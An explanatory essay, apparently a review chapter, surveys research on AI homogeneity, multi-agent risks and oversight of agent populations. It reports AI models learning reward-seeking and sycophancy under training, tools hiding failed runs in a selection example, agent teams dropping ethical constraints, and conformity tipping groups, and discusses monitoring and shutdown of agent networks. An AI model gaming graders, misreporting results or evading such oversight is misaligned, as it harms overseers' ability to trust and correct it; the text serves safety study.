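Copies of a model can become even more alike when they talk to one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave hard arithmetic problems to up to 30 copies of a small model. Thirty copies produced the equivalent of about six equally common answers when each reconsidered its own answers, but about 1.8 when they debated. Agreement is harmless if every copy is right, but the copies' errors also remained strongly correlated.

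### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Research questions often have many possible answers, so the variety of models' answers also matters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, and each model answered each request 50 times. To measure how similar the answers were, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

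Jiang and colleagues found that when a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

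In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and also examined 2,150 that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new metaphors and 90.2% of the original ones, while weaving appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%. One idea dominated, with a long tail of rare ones such as glaciers and candles. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

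Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. By that standard, any two answers on the same topic look alike. Schaeffer and colleagues used a different baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

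The correction matters for a search, because somebody who looks for rare ideas can at least find them. But it doesn't make the models varied. Many of the rare comparisons came from answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used a river.

Neither group compared the models' answers with human ones. People have described time as a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

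### The same task given to people

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment that made such a comparison for metaphors. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and some thought of their own metaphor and then used AI to help explain it. The table shows how close the metaphors were, on average, to the centre of their group's pool, so lower numbers mean more variety.

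| How people used AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| To explain their own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| To supply ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Dong and Yakura then asked three models to imitate each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, even the human pools in which AI had supplied the ideas. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the variety of people working without AI.

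Having the models imitate non-native speakers in the speakers' own languages and then translating the results increased variety but didn't close the gap. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't close it either. One model's output became more varied at the highest temperature, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

The experiment's original plan did not include the simulations, and none of the three models is among the strongest available now. But the results make it less likely that the models are uniform because they faithfully copy human habits, at least in this task.

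### Where the similarity comes from

Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of instructions and good answers, and finally reward it for answers that people prefer or that are correct. Many researchers have blamed the later stages for the loss of variety.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after the instruction stage, and that the later stages added little to this similarity. To test whether the instruction stage was responsible, they took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the five topics they tested. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, such as comparing time to a river.

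They then added one example per topic. When the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of the answers, but when it compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model never adopted it. In a separate test on time, the model adopted a food comparison only after five to seven repetitions. Instruction training therefore seems mostly to reveal and strengthen habits formed in pretraining, though enough repetition can create new ones.

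This would limit the benefit of using models from several companies if they have trained on much of the same text. However, the experiments covered a few fairly small models and mostly metaphors. How often a comparison appeared in the training text didn't predict whether a model would favour it, so we don't yet know how these habits form.

### More productive scientists, a narrower range of topics

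The largest study of AI's effect on the range of research is about human scientists who use AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. When checked against experts' judgements, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

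Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for those that didn't. This figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

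AI may not have caused these differences. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it, although the advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. AI may not have caused the narrower range either, because it works best on topics with plenty of data, and those topics might be close together even if nobody used AI on them. Hao and colleagues found that data availability seemed to strongly influence where scientists used AI, and they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

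Most of the papers also used older methods, such as image classifiers, so many people asking the same chatbot for ideas can't be the main cause of the narrowing. It looks more like the "streetlight effect" that Du and Chung worried about in their AI agents. If so, a community could become narrower even if every member used a different model, because all the models would be most useful in the same areas.

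### Varied methods for a fixed question

By contrast, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (June 2026) concluded in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that OpenAI's Codex matched the variety of human research teams and that Anthropic's Claude Code exceeded it. Some years earlier, 73 teams of social scientists had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They chose different methods and reached different conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to each AI agent 20 times. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, Codex produced 359, and a random sample of 20 human teams produced 342.

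The number of estimates is only part of variety. They also recorded 174 choices an analyst could make, such as which countries to include, and measured how much any two analyses overlapped. A score of 1 means identical choices.

| Analyses compared | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Human with human | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code with Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Codex with Codex | 0.70 |
| Claude Code with Codex | 0.55 |
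| Claude Code with human | 0.38 |
| Codex with human | 0.45 |

By this measure, Claude Code was as varied as people, so copies of a model do not always do the same thing. Codex was much less varied. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled people, although different companies make them. Adding human teams to a group of Claude Code runs would therefore bring in more new methods than adding Codex runs.

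The study gave everyone the same question and data, so it doesn't show that the agents would have chosen varied questions. Copies that use different methods can also share a weakness. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported it rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, even though the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

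### Mixing models

The obvious remedy is to use several models. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams with equal numbers of three small models from different families. The limit on the effective number of independent members rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions and from about 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems. No other change they tried reliably raised the limit, but it still stayed below three.

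The formula helps explain why the gain is small. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between copies of the same model and 0.2 between different models. Copies of one model then have an effective number of at most 1/0.5 = 2, however many there are. With three models in equal numbers, the average correlation in a very large group is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3, so the limit is 3.3. With ten models it is 4.3, and it can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5. Station's mixture of models may have helped it in this way, but the similarities between the models still limit the gain.

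Mixing may matter more over time, as models increasingly learn from text written by other models. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. The models in a group started identical, but each trained on a different part of the same Wikipedia dataset. The models then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided equally among them for the next round of training. After each round, Hodel and West tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

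The single model did best at first because its training text was not divided among several models. But its predictions soon got worse, and over ten rounds the group of four had the best average. The group of 16 started badly and improved. In a longer test of 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round also helped, but less than using more models did. As with transient diversity in Zollman's networks, using more models weakens early performance but improves later results.

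These models were tiny by current standards, and a group can predict Wikipedia well by preserving existing knowledge, without discovering anything new. Still, the result suggests that one base model can produce usefully different members if they learn from different data.

### Giving members different starting points

An easier way to seek variety is to give copies of the same model different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more imaginative prompts, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, spread the answers more widely. Among the answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and many more answers could not be classified. Together with Dong and Yakura's results, this suggests that giving a copy a new personality changes its style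 more than its ideas.

Giving each copy a different place to look should work better, since random starts raised scores considerably in He and colleagues' game. An operator could similarly give each bounded tool its own theory, data set or instrument, but asking the same model to write the list of tasks would bring the problem back. Variety is harder to assign to goal-directed explorers, since those that share a model may also choose similar questions.

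### Keeping people's ideas separate

People can supply some of the missing variety, but only if they come up with their own ideas. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, writers who took ideas from AI produced metaphors that were more alike than the other writers' metaphors, even though both groups had the same range of backgrounds. Those who used AI only after choosing a metaphor kept nearly all of their variety.

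Individuals may have little reason to think for themselves before they consult a model. Independent judges generally gave higher ratings to writers who had received ideas from AI, and the scientists in Hao and colleagues' data who used AI had more successful careers. Kitcher's chemists spread out because each had less chance of winning the prize in a crowded field. Writers whose metaphors resemble everyone else's face no such penalty if judges rate each metaphor separately. A research community that wanted varied questions could ask its members to write theirs down before consulting a model, and reward questions that few others have asked.

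## Whether spreading the search removes the risk or moves it

What a community rewards also affects how safe it is. If one AI system chose the questions, ran the experiments and decided what to do with the results, a fault in its goals could affect every stage. Dividing the work among many bounded tools looks safer because no tool controls enough of the project to steer it, though the project can still go badly without anyone steering it.

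### The case for distribution

Suppose a company uses 50 AI tools to look for a dye that doesn't fade. Some search the literature, some propose compounds and some plan tests, and each stops when its task is done. No tool has a plan for the whole project. If somebody refuses a tool's request for a dangerous chemical, the tool reports that it couldn't finish, whereas an agent whose goal was the dye might look for another way to get the chemical. The tools also have to pass their results to one another, so people can read those results to find where a mistake began. Drexler's proposal to build AI from separate services relies on similar limits.

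These are real advantages, particularly against a system that secretly pursues a long plan. They are greatest when a reliable test can check the results. Chen and colleagues consider it comparatively safe to let AI systems reduce known faults in language models, because a public test decides whether a method works. They contrast this with research that people have to judge, where they may miss errors.

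However, several tools can together form an explorer if one chooses what the others do next. Reading the hand-overs can also miss faults in the rule that selects results, in how the members affect one another, or in where the whole population is heading.

### Selection as an optimiser

Selection still acts on a population without a planner, and repeated selection can spread a trait that nobody intended. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the same equation describes this process in evolution and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded outputs more likely. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe natural selection.

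Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and ω the factor by which one round of selection changes how common that output is. The average of ω is 1. If each output keeps its traits from one round to the next, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) = average of ωs − average of s.

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more common. The full equation has a second term for outputs whose traits change between rounds.

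Suppose 20% of a community's results come from tools that repeat an experiment and report only the best run. These results look better, so selection multiplies their share by 1.4 and the share of the others by 0.9. If ω is this multiplier and s is 1 for selective reports and 0 for honest ones, the average of ωs is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, so the share of selective reports rises from 20% to 28%. If they keep the same relative advantage, they will make up 95% of results after ten rounds. This can happen even if the selector wants only accurate results and no tool plans the change.

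Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. They rewarded only correct answers, but each question came with a hint from a user. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted this change. The model learned to agree with the user even though the reward was for doing arithmetic, partly because a hint that is usually right helps a weak model earn rewards.

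Selection can also narrow a search. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to propose research ideas. In one task, training a small language model, 51 of its first 128 proposals were versions of two common ideas. Near the end of training, 119 of 128 were. These ideas reliably earned a reward, so each proposal may have been sensible, but together they explored few alternatives. The model also began to think for less time before answering, perhaps because longer thinking tended to produce complex ideas that failed to run.

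Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that competition has a similar effect in academia and popular culture, where competing on simple measures of success gradually removes the variety a society needs to adapt. Tan supports this argument with many examples rather than experimental results.

People can change the selection rule, for example by penalising repetition or using several tests, and they can track traits that the rule doesn't reward. Soubki and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring during training, and their equation makes it easier. But somebody has to think of a trait before they can measure it. The selectors in the example would need to suspect that tools were hiding their failed runs.

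### Habits that outlast a task

Training an AI model on many different tasks may encourage bad habits that are useful in all of them, even if it protects against those useful in only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, describes a framework for measuring why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader (whatever scores the answers) will reward and doing that.

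A model that makes 10,000 training attempts at one task gets a lot of practice at that task. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it gets only 100 attempts at each, but it can still use all 10,000 to practise guessing what graders will reward.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple model of this. The expected reward on a task is

pR + (1 − p)L,

where p is the probability that the model reasons about the reward, R is the average reward when it does, and L is the average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. In one version, R starts out higher than L, and reasoning about rewards carries over to other tasks while the specific skills hardly do. Reward-seeking then takes over once there are enough different tasks. The rarer it is at first, the more tasks this requires.

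The essay warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as a sharp division between attempts that seek reward and attempts that don't. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks. Varied training could therefore favour honest general skills instead, if they earn as much reward.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research reports that the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preferences was 33% in an ordinary model and 86% in a version trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. But that version had learned to cheat on purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how often ordinary varied training has this effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that similar motives are at least as plausible, and a test for reward-seeking alone might miss them.

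A task may last only an hour, but a model's training can include thousands of tasks, and every copy of the model starts its next task with the same habits. This weakens the argument that bounded tools are safe because their tasks end.

### Organisations of AI agents

Members that behave well alone may still behave badly together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical behaviour.

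In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based the tasks on cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. In one task, a regional bank wants to grow and increase its profits. It is based on the case of Countrywide, a lender that had done both through discriminatory lending. In the consultancy, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion itself. Other models then scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

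The other two tasks were for a team of programmers. The first was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because they more often refused to write a proposal, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

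Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why, and identified two causes:

- Dividing the task narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those making financial projections or searching the web mostly ignored them. If a manager left an ethical constraint out of an agent's instructions, the agent tended to drop it.
- Agents that noticed a problem often failed to correct it. In the consultancy, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one programmer proposed a method that would maximise false stories. A second programmer had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

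So the team's structure partly undid its members' training. This is a serious problem for the hope that bounded tools will check one another, since a reviewer who sees only one part may miss what is wrong with the whole. But the written messages made it possible to find the causes, as defenders of distribution would expect.

The size of the problem depends on the model. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores were below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

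| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

The gap nearly disappeared with the newer model in two of the three settings. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models. One had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, and the other often couldn't send emails in the right format.

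Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of organisation, that regulators' cases are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that their human raters weren't experts in ethics. Their results therefore don't show that teams are generally less ethical than single agents, but they do show that testing the members separately isn't enough, because the same model can pass alone and do much worse in a team.

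### Conformity and group size

The teams in that study had roles and a shared goal, but groups without either can also go wrong. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, told it which opinion each of the others held, and asked which one it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

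The probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number m is the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second. A larger β means more conformity, and a larger h means a stronger preference for the first opinion. The table shows P for β = 2.

| Current support for the first opinion | P with a weak preference (h = 0.1) | P with a strong preference (h = 0.3) |
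|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |

Support grows when P is higher than current support. With the strong preference, it grows from all three starting points. With the weak preference, it grows from 50% but shrinks from 10% or 30%, so a group that starts at either level usually settles on the opinion its members would otherwise reject.

Groups of Google's Gemma 3 could get trapped in this way on more than 60% of the pairs, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Some opinions were much more stable. Groups of Gemma 3 always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, even when nearly all the agents started out preferring fossil fuels.

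De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinions. On one question about gender, 35 of them changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the change lasted after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. They warn that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a population, but 35 is a large number relative to a group of 50.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that group size matters too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, they simulated a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and earn points if they match. They based the agents' choices on probabilities taken from four language models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the models' preferences, created new ones or reversed them. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended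 to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, those that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with ten agents may therefore give a misleading picture of how a thousand would behave, but a developer who can test the full population may get a clear answer.

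Both studies call these outcomes "collective misalignment", which makes them sound worse than they are. The term means only that a group departs from its members' own leanings, whether or not those leanings are good. The agents also had no evidence to go on except other agents' choices. In a research community, experiments can correct a mistaken majority if somebody keeps running them. Zollman's doctors stopped testing the better drug once they all preferred the other one, and in Station's run without a task, the agents never tested their theory that the station was alive.

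### A direction that nobody chose

A population can also drift in a bad direction while its members follow their instructions and its selection rule works as planned. Suppose laboratories rely on people to review results, and each year they hand a fifth of the reviews still done by people to AI because it is faster and cheaper. After ten years, people do 11% of the reviewing. Each decision may have been reasonable, but perhaps nobody would have chosen the result. By then, researchers might be choosing questions that appeal to AI reviewers, and few people would know the field well enough to object.

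*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes this argument about society as a whole. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces much of that work, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The effects may reinforce one another. For example, companies that need few workers may gain political influence and use it to weaken the laws that protect everyone else.

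One reply is that people would still own the companies and could tax or regulate them, and AI advisers might help voters understand what is happening. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable, but it assumes that people act while they still have influence. The paper's main worry is that they would lose that influence in steps too small to provoke a response. The paper's argument rests mainly on incentives and historical comparisons, so it is harder to test than claims about a team of agents.

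Changing course could put a competitor at a disadvantage. Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, asks whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage against others, such as "locust-like" ones. A laboratory that keeps its human reviewers, for instance, may fall behind one that doesn't. Requiring every laboratory to keep some human review could remove this disadvantage, but someone would need the authority to enforce the rule.

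### Safeguards for a whole population

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies similar concerns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task people routinely do. The paper argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, with no single agent being generally intelligent. One agent might find company reports, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assign the work. A better way of assigning tasks could suddenly make the whole network much more capable, and developers who test one agent at a time might not notice.

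People could also be part of the patchwork, with agents setting the objectives and hiring human experts for narrow jobs. This would reverse the arrangement in which people select the work of bounded tools, but someone who only counted the people involved might not notice the difference.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: the design of the market in which agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The first layer builds on the sandbox economies in their *Virtual Agent Economies*. It would keep agents away from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and a person would check agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. For monitoring, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents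 form stable, closely connected groups.

They say several layers would work well together if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous events. If they fail independently, all four will miss only 1 event in 10,000. But if 5% of events are of a kind that no layer can detect, all four will miss about 1 in 20. This could easily happen if the monitors run on the same language model as the agents, or if every layer examines agents separately.

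Human checking would also slow a research community down, and reviewers who already see only a small part of the results would have to look for dangers as well as discoveries. Checking everything would be less practical than checking the few outputs that could do serious harm, such as instructions for making a new virus. This requires a reliable way to tell which outputs those are.

### Who could notice and stop it

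Members of a population are sometimes the first to notice a problem. In the AI consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues could stop emailing them. An organisation could give every member a channel, which other members can't block, for reporting concerns to someone outside the team. That person would need to see the whole project and have the power to halt it.

Monitoring and stopping a population of agents is feasible within one company, which can keep all the messages and switch off all the tools. It may even be easier than stopping a single capable agent that tries to keep running. It is harder in an open community such as EinsteinArena, where the organisers can close the website but the agents belong to other people. In a market, regulators may see only part of what happens, and thousands of businesses may depend on the agents that the regulators want to stop.

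The groups that De Marzo and colleagues tipped into a new opinion kept it after the stubborn agents had left, so removing the cause of a problem may not undo it. If people have stopped reviewing research, switching off the AI reviewers won't immediately restore their lost expertise. A community that wants to be able to change course therefore has to keep some people reviewing while the AI reviewers still seem to be doing well.
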